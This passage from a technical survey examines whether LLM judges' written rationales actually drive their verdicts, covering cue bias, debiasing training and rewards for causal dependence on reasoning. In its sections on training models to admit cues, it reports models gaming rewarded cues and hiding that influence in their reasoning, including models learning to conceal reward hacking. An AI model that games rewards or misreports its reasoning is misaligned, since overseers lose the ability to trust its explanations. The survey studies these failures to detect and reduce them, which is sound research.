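which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for opposite ones. They report an average of 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their reasons.

These numbers are hard to believe, because a distance of 0.75 means a cosine of −0.5, and two explanations of the same choice between the same summaries should be much more alike than that. In another test, which lengthened one summary without adding content, the distances were 0.14 to 0.18 with the ordinary prompt. Those are far more plausible and suggest that the reasons changed modestly.

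Tapwal and colleagues also checked whether the rationale leaned toward a description of the label that the condition favored. Mistral-7B's rationales did so about 43% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B's 25 to 35%, and the other models' 10% or less. They treat 43% as strong alignment, but rationales that leaned at random would favor that label about 50% of the time. It would help to know how often rationales written without labels lean the same way.

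### Writing the evidence first

The paper's remedy, *Proof-Before-Preference*, splits the judgment into steps. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes a passage to support each note. It can't edit the notes afterwards. It then uses them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion, and the scores determine the verdict.

Under this protocol, the judges declared a tie in 82 to 94% of pairs without labels and in 82 to 93% with true or swapped labels. The remaining verdicts split almost evenly between the two summaries. After seeing the corrected labels, the judges revised only 5 to 22% of their verdicts.

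Asking for reasons under the same four headings, but without fixing the evidence first, worked much less well. With this prompt, Mistral-7B declared 710 ties when it saw no labels. When it saw the true labels, it declared 76 ties and picked summary 1 in 920 pairs. When one summary contained padding, 48 to 70% of the rationales echoed the cue, compared with 30 to 55% for the ordinary prompt and 15 to 26% for Proof-Before-Preference. Criteria such as completeness apparently let a judge justify its preference for a long answer in terms that sound legitimate.

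Proof-Before-Preference prompts downloaded models without training them, so a developer who removes the protocol loses its benefit. It also doesn't strictly separate the notes from the verdict, because the published template still includes both summaries and their labels and relies only on an instruction to make the judge score from the notes.

The many ties also make the results look better than they might elsewhere, because a judge that always declares a tie is perfectly cue-invariant. A tie was usually the right verdict for these summaries, but a judge that supplies training rewards is most useful for pairs in which one answer is better.

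### Rewarding a judge for being right in both orders

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a judge to resist the influence of answer order, including both orders of each pair in the same batch. They trained it on 22,000 synthetic comparisons, 17,000 based on ordinary chat requests and 5,000 on math problems. For the chat requests, a language model produced the worse answer by responding to an altered version of the request. For the math problems, the worse answer was one with the wrong result, so in both cases the correct verdict was known without human annotators.

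Their *verdict consistency reward* is 1 only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders. If $q_{AB}$ and $q_{BA}$ are the two orders, and the judge samples its verdicts independently, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\pi(v^*\mid q_{AB})\,\pi(v^*\mid q_{BA}),$$

where $\pi(v^*\mid q)$ is again the probability of the correct verdict. Consider a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first. It is right in one order and wrong in the other, so an ordinary outcome reward gives it 0.5 on average, as much as it would get by tossing a coin. The two-order reward gives it 0, and the coin-tosser gets 0.25.

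The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers to questions with checkable solutions. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Right in both orders | Verdict changes with the order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| Outcome reward, one order per pair | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Outcome reward, both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Two-order reward | 43.9 | 28.7 |

Training the judge on both orders made almost no difference on this benchmark until the reward depended on getting both right. On JudgeBench, adding the second order had the larger effect. It cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order from 32.9% to 27.7%, and the two-order reward lowered it only to 26.0%. The paper's main results, including those for its 70-billion-parameter judge, match the versions trained with both orders and the ordinary outcome reward. The 70-billion-parameter judge still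 changed its verdict on 21.9% of the PPE Correctness pairs.

The table also shows that some of the verdicts that became consistent were wrong. Compared with the outcome reward on both orders, the two-order reward reduced the share of changing verdicts by 8.1 points but raised the share that were right in both orders by only 4.8. The other 3.3 points were pairs that the judge now got wrong in both orders. Once order no longer decided these close comparisons, the judge may have misread the content or relied on another cue, such as length.

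Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect its scores. It was right on 53.8% of the PPE Correctness pairs and gave tied scores on 9.4%. Removing a cue from the input evidently works better than training a judge to ignore it, but a developer can't remove an answer's length or tone.

The formula for the two-order reward doesn't include the rationale, so the reward constrains the reasons no more than an outcome reward does. The paper's analysis of the rationales covers their length and some common habits, such as listing criteria and writing a reference answer for comparison. These habits could well improve the verdicts, but they don't show whether the reasons in the rationale determined the verdicts.

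### Counterexamples to a shortcut

A developer can't swap long and short answers the way one swaps their order, and so needs examples in which length or style points to the wrong verdict. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, made an early collection of them. By studying the mistakes of existing judges, they identified six kinds of answer that judges tended to overrate:

- long answers
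- answers full of specifics such as numbers and citations
- answers that invent the missing material when a request is incomplete
- answers that continue a text instead of following the instruction about it
- answers to a question inside the text instead of the main request
- answers that repeat familiar facts where the request calls for something else

Park and colleagues' 8,504 training pairs each contain a plain good answer and an attractive bad one. For 3,062 of them, GPT-4 wrote a request that resembled the original but asked for something different, and answered that instead. For the others, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate fault, such as a factual error or an omission. To keep only difficult pairs, the researchers discarded those that two existing judges both got right.

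They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 268,000 human preferences, with and without the new pairs. On 80 handmade tests of the six biases, each run in both orders, the new pairs raised accuracy from 66.3% to 85.0%. The gain was largest for invented material (34.6% to 92.3%) and smaller for length (76.5% to 85.3%), where the human preferences alone had already helped a lot.

The judge also became less sensitive to the order of the responses, although the new pairs didn't target this. Its verdicts agreed across both orders 89.0% of the time, up from 79.5%. Leaving out the swapped copies of the training pairs had no consistent effect on this agreement. DECERT's judges also became less sensitive to order after training that rewarded well-supported rationales. A likely explanation is that a judge that has found a serious error doesn't need to rely on order to choose between the responses.

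Park and colleagues warn that a set of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and they recommend using theirs only alongside other data. A judge could learn to distrust polish rather than find errors. Since GPT-4 wrote most of the bad answers, the judge could also learn to reject GPT-4's style, which Park and colleagues suggest as one possible reason for the gains. When they trained a reward model that outputs only a score on similar data, its accuracy on tests with familiar facts fell from 91.7% to 58.3%, though there were only 24 such tests.

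All these results concern verdicts. A judge that rejects answers because they are polished could still cite errors in its rationales, which might look the same as those of a judge that rejected the answers because of the errors.

### Training on reasoning written without the cue

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 on its own reasoning. The model first answers a multiple-choice question step by step. The researchers then add a cue to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B, and fine-tune the model to respond with its original reasoning. They don't need to know the right answer. The cue points to a random option, so the model should learn that the cue is uninformative rather than always wrong, which avoids the opposite bias that worries Park and colleagues.

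The only cue in the 10,000 training examples was the user's suggestion, worded in 64 different ways. The researchers tested the model on that cue and eight others. For most cues, the figures below are the increase, in percentage points, in how often a model gave the wrong answer the cue pointed to. For "Are you sure?" and the order of answers, they are the share of responses that changed. The control model had the same amount of extra training, but on its own answers to questions without cues.

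| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Average bias across the untrained cues fell by 37%, so the training may also reduce biases that nobody has thought of yet. But bias from the order of answers, the only cue here that the researchers tested on a judging task, fell no more than it did in the control. Chua and colleagues suggest that order is harder because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to ignore. Every prompt also has to put the answers in some order, so their method has no unbiased reasoning to copy. The training also didn't make the model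 more consistent across paraphrases of the same question.

A developer could train a judge to ignore source labels this way, since they can easily get the judge's judgment of the same pair without labels. To train it to ignore length, the developer would need a shorter answer that is equally good, and it isn't always clear what that would be.

Unlike the studies of order and style, this one examined the reasoning directly. The authors read 971 of the models' responses to questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and found that consistency training reduced rationalization. The share of GPT-3.5's responses that followed a cue to the wrong answer and argued coherently for it fell from 27.2% to 15.1%. In one such argument, the model claims that a falling stock of capital goods promotes growth because it means that businesses are investing in newer technology. The argument supports the answer,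 so a check for contradictions would not flag it.

Training the models to ignore biasing cues didn't make the responses that were still biased any more likely to disclose the cue's influence. A check of 1,040 responses that agreed with a cue found that, for most cues, the models never mentioned the influence. When the cue was the user's suggestion, GPT-3.5 mentioned its influence in 4% of cases before training and in none afterwards.

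### Training a model to admit the cue

A model that has learned to ignore a cue may later be trained on labels that reward following it. This can happen to judges trained on human preferences, which can get more reward by favoring long answers if the annotators favored them. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) studied an extreme version of this problem with Llama-3.1-8B and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. On 90% of the training questions, the model was rewarded for choosing a wrong answer that a cue pointed to. One such cue was a statement that a Stanford professor favored that answer.

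Before this reinforcement learning, they tried preparing the model with either Chua and colleagues' consistency training or *verbalization fine-tuning*, which teaches the model to mention when a cue influences it. For the latter, they collected questions on which the model followed a cue without mentioning it. Claude Sonnet 4 then took the reasoning the model had written without the cue and minimally edited it to follow the cue and mention its influence. Where the cue had made no difference, they trained the model on its reasoning without the cue, as in consistency training. Both methods used the same two cues, and the main results are for five other cues.

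The researchers measured *undisclosed cue use*, the share of all responses in which the model follows the cue without admitting it:

$$\text{undisclosed use}=\text{cue influence}\times(1-\text{admission rate}).$$

| Preparation | Undisclosed use before RL | Admission rate before RL | Admission rate after RL | Undisclosed use after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Consistency training | 2.5% | 4% | 1% | 99% |
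| Verbalization fine-tuning | 6% | 43% | 94% | 6% |

After reinforcement learning, all three models followed the cue at least 99% of the time, so the differences between them come almost entirely from how often their rationales disclosed it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other reasoning models, which came to rely more on hints in the prompt without disclosing this proportionately more often.

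Consistency training worked best when the cue was not rewarded, but worst once reinforcement learning rewarded it. It had taught the model both to ignore the cue and to leave it out of its reasoning, and reinforcement learning undid only the first. A judge that passes a cue test before its final round of training may therefore fail it afterwards, and its rationales will be even less likely to reveal this than those of a judge that had no debiasing training.

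An admission is only informative if the model doesn't make it all the time. Before reinforcement learning, the model with verbalization fine-tuning correctly made no admission in 97% of cases where an untrained cue hadn't affected its answer. Turpin and colleagues averaged this rate with the admission rate, which gives 50% for a model that admits at random. The average began at 68%, rose to 77% during reinforcement learning, and then fell to 57% as the model came to admit almost every time. By then it was also following the cue almost every time, so its admissions were mostly true, but they no longer showed which answers the cue had affected.

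The admissions also became less detailed. Early ones usually included both the answer the analysis supported and the answer the cue favored. Later ones were mostly like "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C", from which a reader can't tell what the model would have chosen without the hint.

### What a judge's admission is good for

A judge with this training might write that it prefers answer A mainly because A is longer. That rationale would be more faithful, but the policy's reward depends only on the verdict, so the policy will still learn to write long answers unless someone acts on what the judge wrote.

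Turpin and colleagues suggest two ways to act on admissions. Developers can use them to find and fix a flaw in the reward before training again. If a judge cites length in a third of its rationales, for instance, they can collect better labels for pairs that differ in length. Developers can also reject responses that contain an admission, which for a judge would mean discarding the verdict or sending the pair to a person. But the pairs on which length sways the judge may be the close ones, and if those verdicts are discarded, the policy would learn little from close pairs.

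Punishing the judge for admitting its biases would be a mistake. Turpin and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which enough pressure of this kind taught models to hide their reward hacking instead of stopping it. Rewards for agreement with a reference, such as those in RationaleRM and R-Align, can unintentionally punish these admissions too, so a judge that has been taught to admit its biases might well stop doing so if it is then trained with either reward.

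Debiasing is better than training a judge to admit a cue's influence when the labels are sound and the developer can vary the cue, because it improves the verdict itself. If the labels reward the cue, further training may undo the debiasing, while admissions at least make the fault visible. However, the evidence for admissions comes from hints inserted into multiple-choice questions. A preference for a certain tone is harder to isolate and may be harder for a judge to report.

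### What invariance doesn't cover

Tapwal and colleagues describe cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. They are right that it isn't sufficient, but it isn't strictly necessary for faithfulness, since a biased judge's rationale can cite the cue that influenced its verdict.

One reason is that no list of cues is complete. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their six biases aren't exhaustive and that biases vary between models. Training also transfers too unevenly to untrained cues to make up for the omissions.

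Removing a cue's influence is also sometimes wrong. Source labels and answer order should never affect the verdict, but length matters when a user asks for a brief reply, and a confident tone matters when the facts are uncertain. A judge that had learned to ignore length completely would make mistakes when the user wants brevity. In those cases it needs to consider length and give it as a reason, which may be hard for a judge trained on rationales that never mention length.

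Even with a complete list of cues, the two invariance conditions couldn't establish which feature *of the answers* decided the verdict, because they keep the answers fixed and vary only what accompanies them. Suppose a judge ignores every irrelevant cue and picks answer A because B gets a date wrong, but writes that A has the warmer tone. Both conditions hold, since no cue affects the verdict or the rationale. The verdict is right and the remark about tone may be true, but the rationale is unfaithful because tone didn't decide the verdict. Correcting the date in B would reveal this, because the judge would no longer prefer A even though neither answer's tone had changed.

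## Can the verdict's dependence on the rationale be rewarded directly?

The rewards described so far grade the rationale, the verdict or both, but none tests whether changing the judge's rationale changes the verdict. The result of that test can be used as a training reward. Several research groups tried this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with models that solve reasoning problems, and only one group trained a judge.

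### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a judge comparing two unlabeled answers picks answer A 50% of the time. Labeling answer A as expert-written raises this to 80%, so the label's total effect is 0.30. To measure how much of this effect bypasses the rationale, we can give the judge the label and a rationale it wrote without the label, then have it write only the verdict. If it now picks A 74% of the time, the label's *direct effect*, which bypasses the rationale, is 0.24. The remaining 0.06 is the *indirect effect*, which appears only when the judge also writes a new rationale with the label in view.

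Write $q_0$ and $q_1$ for the input without and with the label, and $r_0$ and $r_1$ for the rationales the judge writes in each case. The total effect is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\pi(A\mid q_1,r_0)]-\mathbb{E}[\pi(A\mid q_0,r_0)]}_{\text{direct: }0.74-0.50}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\pi(A\mid q_1,r_1)]-\mathbb{E}[\pi(A\mid q_1,r_0)]}_{\text{indirect: }0.80-0.74}.$$

(Starting from $r_1$ and removing the label can give a different split, because the label may count for more alongside some rationales than others.)

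Causal dependence is a separate matter: it concerns how the verdict changes when the rationale changes and the input doesn't. Suppose replacing the judge's rationale with a strong argument for B lowers the probability of A from 0.80 to 0.25. The verdict depends heavily on the rationale, yet most of the label's influence still bypasses it. This can happen because a strong argument for B can outweigh the label, while the judge's usual rationales leave enough doubt for the label to change the verdict. A reward based only on replacing the rationale could therefore leave the bias in place.

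*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares the two routes in models that do arithmetic with hints. It changes the hint either in the prompt or in the written reasoning and measures how far each change shifts the model's answers. If $P$ is the shift from changing the prompt and $C$ the shift from changing the reasoning, the summary score is $(C-P)/(C+P)$, which is positive when the reasoning matters more. Using the probabilities above in place of the paper's measure, the judge would score (0.06 − 0.24)/0.30 = −0.6. Three quarters of the hints in training were correct, so a model could reach about 75% accuracy by copying them. The paper's modified training moved more of the hint's influence onto the written reasoning than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

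### Rewarding a change of answer

The simplest rewards are based on how the answer changes when the reasoning is disturbed. *LIFT* (2025) replaces one step and measures the drop in the log-probability of the original answer. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the step's score is log 2, or 0.69. The model is then fine-tuned to depend more on its steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) proposes dropping a random step during reinforcement learning, then rewarding the model if its answer changes and penalizing it if it doesn't. *CRoS* (2026) bases its reward on scrambled reasoning and adds it to the outcome reward only when the answer is correct, so a model can't earn it by depending on reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

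None of these tests used judges, and dropping single steps would work badly for them. Suppose a rationale says that answer B gets a date wrong and also ignores the word limit. Either fault is enough to prefer A, so removing one leaves the verdict unchanged, and the reward counts both as irrelevant to the verdict. The judge could get a higher reward by mentioning only one fault, or by becoming so unsure that any omission changes its verdict. Replacing the whole rationale removes the incentive to mention only one fault, but not the incentive to be unsure.

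### Can another model finish the argument?

Reasoning that supports an answer should lead other readers to it as well. REMUL, a method introduced in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026), is based on this idea. A "speaker" model reasons its way to an answer. REMUL cuts the reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and gives each shortened version, along with the question, to three "listener" models, which continue from there. The speaker gets a point for each of the nine resulting answers that matches its own, whether or not it is correct.

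The speakers were reasoning models, not judges. The table shows averages for one of them, Qwen3-14B, over four benchmarks of logic and other multi-step problems. "Admits the hint" is how often the model cited a user's hint when that hint had changed its answer. "Reasoning needed" runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model needs more of its reasoning to answer correctly.

| Training | Accuracy | Admits the hint | Reasoning needed |
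|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 |
| Matching reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 |
| Correctness reward only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.428 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 |

Each reward alone improved its own target and harmed the other's. Training on their sum left the model slightly worse on both accuracy and admissions than it was before training. During that training, the matching reward rose slowly and the correctness reward stalled.

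The formula suggests one reason. Sivakumaran and colleagues describe the two rewards as equal, but a correct answer adds only 3 points and matches can add up to 9. A speaker that solves a hard problem in an unusual way and gets two matches earns 5 points, while one that makes the same mistake as every listener earns 9.

REMUL handles the conflict by training for the two goals separately. It first trains the speaker with GRPO, rewarding only matches. It then fine-tunes a small set of added weights on the correct answers, excluding the reasoning tokens from the loss. This recovers the accuracy and keeps most of the other gains.

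The second stage is risky for a judge because, if the rationale supports B but the label is A, training only the verdict makes "A" more likely *after an argument for B*, which strengthens the direct route. REMUL's results may show a trace of this effect, since "reasoning needed" fell from 0.483 to 0.462 in the second stage, and the model's sensitivity to mistakes planted in its reasoning fell from 0.739 to 0.728. Both drops are small and could have other causes.

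The gain in admissions is small too. On the hardest benchmark, there were 35 admissions in 59 cases instead of 34 in 60. REMUL also made the model more likely to adopt a user's suggested answer (41.8% compared with 38.6%). Over all four benchmarks, the share of all answers that changed after a hint without an admission fell only from 13.2% to 12.2%. A gain on one measure of this kind may not carry over to others.

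Training takes a lot of compute because the speaker writes five attempts at each question and each attempt needs nine continuations. Less demanding versions did worse. With one randomly chosen listener, most of the gains disappeared. With three copies of the speaker's own model, accuracy held up but admissions improved less. After training, only the speaker is needed.

Using listeners to train a judge would raise two further problems. First, the listeners see the answers as well as the rationale, so if they share the judge's bias toward bullet points, they will match its verdict even when the rationale is useless. A fairer reward would subtract the matches they produce without any rationale. Second, a judge could state its verdict in the first line of the rationale, where any listener can copy it. Qwen3-14B doesn't seem to have done this, since its verdicts came to depend on more of its reasoning,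 but the reward doesn't prevent it.

### Predicting behavior on altered inputs

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) add a cue to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and have a model reason and answer. A second model, the *simulator*, reads the question with its cue, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. Hase and Potts count the reasoning as faithful if the prediction is right.

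For the judge with the expert label, this would reward a rationale for saying that the label changed the verdict when it did, and for not saying so when it didn't. The judge may still follow the label. The reward concerns the label's whole effect of 0.30 on the verdict, by any route, so it targets faithfulness more closely than the verdict's causal dependence on the rationale.

A second simulator makes the same prediction from the answer alone. If it succeeds where the first one fails, the reasoning was misleading, and training weights the example accordingly. The model then rewrites the misleading reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction from the first simulator. Training makes the successful versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely. Hase and Potts found this five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone, which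 depends on the model producing faithful reasoning by itself.

They tested the method on reasoning models, using questions with two possible answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the simulator's score on cues rose by 35 points. The score is the geometric mean of two rates, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears, so a model gains little by admitting influence every time. For example, rates of 40% and 90% give a score of 60%. In their own comparison, the method gained 27 points and the verbalization fine-tuning of Turpin and colleagues gained 5.

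The method helped much less with general changes to a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most, where the simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points. The training also didn't transfer to cues against an answer. Both limits matter for judges. Removing a source label is like removing a cue, but predicting whether the judge would still prefer A if B had the right date is closer to the general case, and cue invariance can't settle that kind of question.

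A judge that always picks the first answer and says so would be perfectly predictable. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that training for consistency can produce such degenerate solutions. They suggest combining it with an ordinary objective or limiting how far the model may drift. Hase and Potts take a related precaution by mixing in the model's existing answers to the altered questions, which helps keep its behavior stable while its reasoning changes.

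### With and without the rationale

The one reward tested on a judge comes from researchers at Capital One. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ADAGUARD*, train a safety judge that reads a user's message and a list of policies, and decides whether the message violates each one. The judge predicts how hard each decision is and reasons only about the hard ones. Whenever it reasons during training, a second sample gives its verdict without reasoning, and the reward compares the two:

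| Verdict with reasoning | Verdict without reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1.5 |
| Right | Right | 1.0 if the case is hard, 0.8 if easy |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |

GPT-OSS-120B also grades the reasoning, and the grade scales the reward. A cap prevents well-written reasoning from increasing the reward when the verdict would have been right without the reasoning.

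By the end of training, reasoning corrected about 23% of verdicts and made about 17% wrong in a judge built on Gemma4-E4B. For Nemotron-Nano-4B, the figures were 20% and 18%. The 40% of verdicts that changed in the Gemma judge does not establish strong dependence on the reasoning, because two samples can also differ by chance. A judge that was right 76% of the time with reasoning and 70% without it would produce the same 23% and 17% if the two verdicts were statistically independent. Comparing two samples without reasoning would show how much of the 40% is due to chance.

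The reward clearly made the judge more efficient. Without the comparison, the judge soon reasoned on nearly every policy and scored about 80 on F1, the measure of accuracy used here. With the comparison alone, it reasoned on 25% of them and scored 78.1. Adding the grades raised the score to 80.0, with reasoning on 37%. The finished judge took 7.45 seconds per example on average, compared with 11.55 when it always reasoned and 2.64 when it never did. Training requires an extra verdict for each reasoned decision, plus the grader.

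Kazemi Rad and colleagues measure whether reasoning helps, not whether the verdict follows from it. Their reward can even discourage the judge from following its reasoning. If the judge reasons badly about a case it would otherwise get right, it loses 1.25 points for following the reasoning and gains up to 1 for contradicting it. An outcome reward also favors contradicting the reasoning here, but by a smaller margin.

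### A bonus that brought no measurable gain

The clearest warning comes from *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. Like a judge of answers, the model writes its reasoning and then a single token for its decision. Speaking is right at only about 13% of the decision points.

They used GRPO with either an outcome reward or

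$$R=\mathbf{1}(\text{decision correct})\,(1+0.3\cdot\text{dep}),$$

where dep is 1 if the decision after the full reasoning differs from the decision after a shortened version, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision therefore earns 1.3 if it depends on the rest of the reasoning and 1 if it doesn't.

To measure dependence separately, they disturbed the reasoning in two ways. In the untrained model, cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, which seems to show that they depended on it. But replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The difference of 0.126 is their measure of how much the content of the first half held the decision in place. After training, it came out as follows:

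| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 |
| With the dependence bonus | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 |

All six trained models scored below the untrained one. The average was 0.084 with the bonus and 0.029 without it, but the outcome-only runs differed by up to 0.18, so three runs of each version can't establish that the bonus helped. With only one run of each, the bonus could have appeared to help a lot (run 2) or to hurt (run 3). The decisions were no better either, with an F1 score of 0.536 before training, 0.520 with the outcome reward and 0.500 with the bonus, or 0.549 in a variant that compared the full reasoning with none.

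Mendi and Bent attribute the failure to how the model behaves without reasoning. It then speaks at 98.9% of the moments when it should stay silent. Disturbing its reasoning pushes it back toward this behavior, and nearly all the decisions that changed went from silence to speaking. The model could therefore earn the bonus by making its decision depend on an intact block of reasoning, whatever the block contained. Mendi and Bent conclude that the content had a real but modest influence, and that much of the apparent dependence was on having a block of reasoning at all.

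The filler test doesn't fully prove this explanation. Filler removes all of the rationale's content, while cutting the rationale in half removes only some of it, so a model whose verdicts depended only on content would also change more of them with filler. The direction of the changes is better evidence for the explanation. Replacing the rationale with a complete, well-formed one that had different content would have been a cleaner test.

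The bonus also had little chance to work, because in about 15 of every 16 groups, GRPO's samples all received the same reward and the model learned nothing from them. A stronger run reduced this to about 3 in 16 groups and still didn't raise the F1 score, but the paper doesn't report that run's effect on dependence. The null result is good evidence against this bonus and weaker evidence against rewarding dependence in general.

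One thing did seem to improve. The model's stated reason for speaking matched the correct category in 37.8% of cases before training, 42.5% after outcome training and 47.4% with the bonus. Reference agreement apparently rose without any gain in causal dependence. (The categories are vague, since two human annotators gave the same one in only 38.3% of cases.)

### Changing the content and nothing else

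Shortening a rationale changes its form and its content at once, so a reward based on it pays for dependence on either. A valid reward has to compare texts that have the same form. For a judge, these could be two complete rationales of similar length and style, one a paraphrase of the original and the other an argument for the other answer. If $v$ is the original verdict, and $v_{\text{same}}$ and $v_{\text{opp}}$ are the verdicts after the two replacements, the bonus becomes

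$$\text{dep}=\mathbf{1}(v_{\text{opp}}\neq v)-\mathbf{1}(v_{\text{same}}\neq v).$$

Take four judges that all originally picked B:

| Judge | Cut short | Paraphrase | Argument for A | Bonus for cutting | Controlled bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the argument | A or B | B | A | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Reverts to A when the text breaks off | A | B | B | 1 | 0 |
| Reverts to A after any text it didn't write | A | A | A | 1 | 0 |
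| Ignores the rationale | B | B | B | 0 | 0 |

Only the first judge receives the controlled bonus. The paraphrase also ensures that random verdicts earn no bonus on average, because a judge that tosses a coin changes its verdict equally often after both replacements. The bonus should still apply only to correct verdicts, as in *Why2Speak* and *CRoS*, because otherwise a judge would be rewarded for following its own bad arguments.

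This needs two more rationales for each judgment, though each additional verdict takes only one token. When GRPO's eight judgments of a pair disagree, their rationales already include arguments for both answers in the judge's own style, which could be reused. For easy pairs, on which all eight agree, a separate writer would have to supply the opposing arguments.

### When the rationale is only a signal

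A judge could earn the controlled bonus every time and still give reasons that don't affect its verdict. Suppose that bullet points make it favor answer A immediately. It opens its rationale with "Answer A is stronger", adds plausible remarks about accuracy or empathy, and then bases its verdict only on the opening words. Paraphrasing the rationale leaves the verdict at A. Replacing it with an argument for B that opens with "Answer B is stronger" changes the verdict to B. The verdict depends completely on the rationale, but only because the opening words carry forward the judge's initial choice.

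The expert label can work in the same way. Even if training eliminates its direct effect on the verdict, the whole 0.30 can still pass through a rationale that never mentions the label. Making a cue act through the rationale therefore helps an auditor only if its influence is visible there. For this reason, it's useful that *Faithfulness as Information Flow* also tracks how often the model mentions the hint.

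A more demanding test would keep the sentence that says A is better but replace the reasons with ones that favor B. A judge that weighs the reasons should move toward B, while one that copies the stated conclusion will stay with A. The judge might also take its verdict from a subtler signal, such as the word "clear" or which answer the rationale discusses first. REMUL's listeners offer some protection against a signal private to the judge, since other models may not react to it, but none against a stated verdict. Finding subtler signals may require intervening on the judge's internal activations.

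### What carries over to a one-token verdict

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) combines two conditions, each of which catches failures the other misses. The first, *stance consistency*, requires the reasoning, any explanation and the answer to support the same option. The model may change its position along the way if it identifies what was wrong with the earlier part. The second, *causal influence*, requires the model's later reasoning or answer to change when its reasoning is started with a flawed argument for a different answer. A model passes only if it is consistent both with and without the planted argument and the argument had an effect. *RFEval* counts only cases in which the argument opposes the model's original position, because an unchanged answer would otherwise not show whether the argument had been ignored.

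They tested twelve open reasoning models on 7,186 problems, and 49.7% of the cases they could evaluate failed. Most failed because of inconsistencies after the planted argument, and fewer because the argument had no influence. In a *silent correction*, for example, the model goes along with the flawed argument and then gives a different answer without saying where the argument went wrong. The average pass rate was 24% for code and 28% for math, but 70% for legal decisions and 58% for deciding whether a research paper was acceptable, the task most like judging.

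Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the pass rate from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Fu and colleagues found that such training made answers depend more on the written steps. Both findings can be true despite the apparent conflict, since a model may depend on its reasoning more often and still contradict it when it detects a mistake.

Stance consistency is easy to apply to judges, and DECERT's decision-support score already measures something close to it. Causal influence becomes simpler, because a judge that writes its verdict immediately after a planted rationale produces no further reasoning, so only the verdict can change.

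Measuring that change by probability, as *LIFT* does, may not work when the verdict is a single token. Mendi and Bent found that their model gave its decision token a probability close to 1 whether the reasoning was present, absent or corrupted, so the measure showed no contribution from any step. Kazemi Rad and colleagues compare whole verdicts partly for this reason.

It is harder to decide how a judge *should* respond to a planted argument. By RFEval's definition, a model that points out the flaw and returns to its original answer fails the test of causal influence, because its position hasn't changed. Using this test as a training reward would encourage judges to accept flawed arguments. The problem is worse for a judge that outputs only a one-token verdict, because it can't point out the flaw. If the planted rationale falsely claims that answer A gets a date wrong, the judge must either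 accept the claim or give a verdict that contradicts the rationale.

One way to avoid this problem is to let the judge keep writing after the planted text, so it can explicitly correct the error. Another is to plant only true arguments. In the example of the user who froze during a presentation, the planted rationale could be that answer B explains the fear response in more detail, which is true. If the judge then prefers B, it has relied on a poor reason but not on a false claim.

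## Does a judge with better rationales train a better model?

A policy's reward depends only on the verdict, so two judges that always reach the same verdicts will train the same policy, whatever reasons they write. Better rationales can therefore help only if they come with better verdicts on the answers the policy writes during training. R-Align and RationaleRM both trained policies to test this, and both report gains.

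### How a reason could reach the policy

Suppose one judge always picks the answer with bullet points, another looks for factual errors, and both are right on 75% of ordinary pairs. Benchmark accuracy can't distinguish them.

The first judge's policy can beat reference answers that have no bullet points by putting everything in bullet points, as in the first section's example. Its answers can then get worse without losing reward. The second judge's policy still has to avoid errors. If each judge's rationales mention what it bases its verdicts on, they would have given some warning of this.

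Better rationales lead to a better model only if the judge's verdict depends on them, or if training on rationales also changes what the judge detects when it reaches a verdict without using them. A judge that learned only to write about errors, without changing its verdicts, would train the same policy as before.

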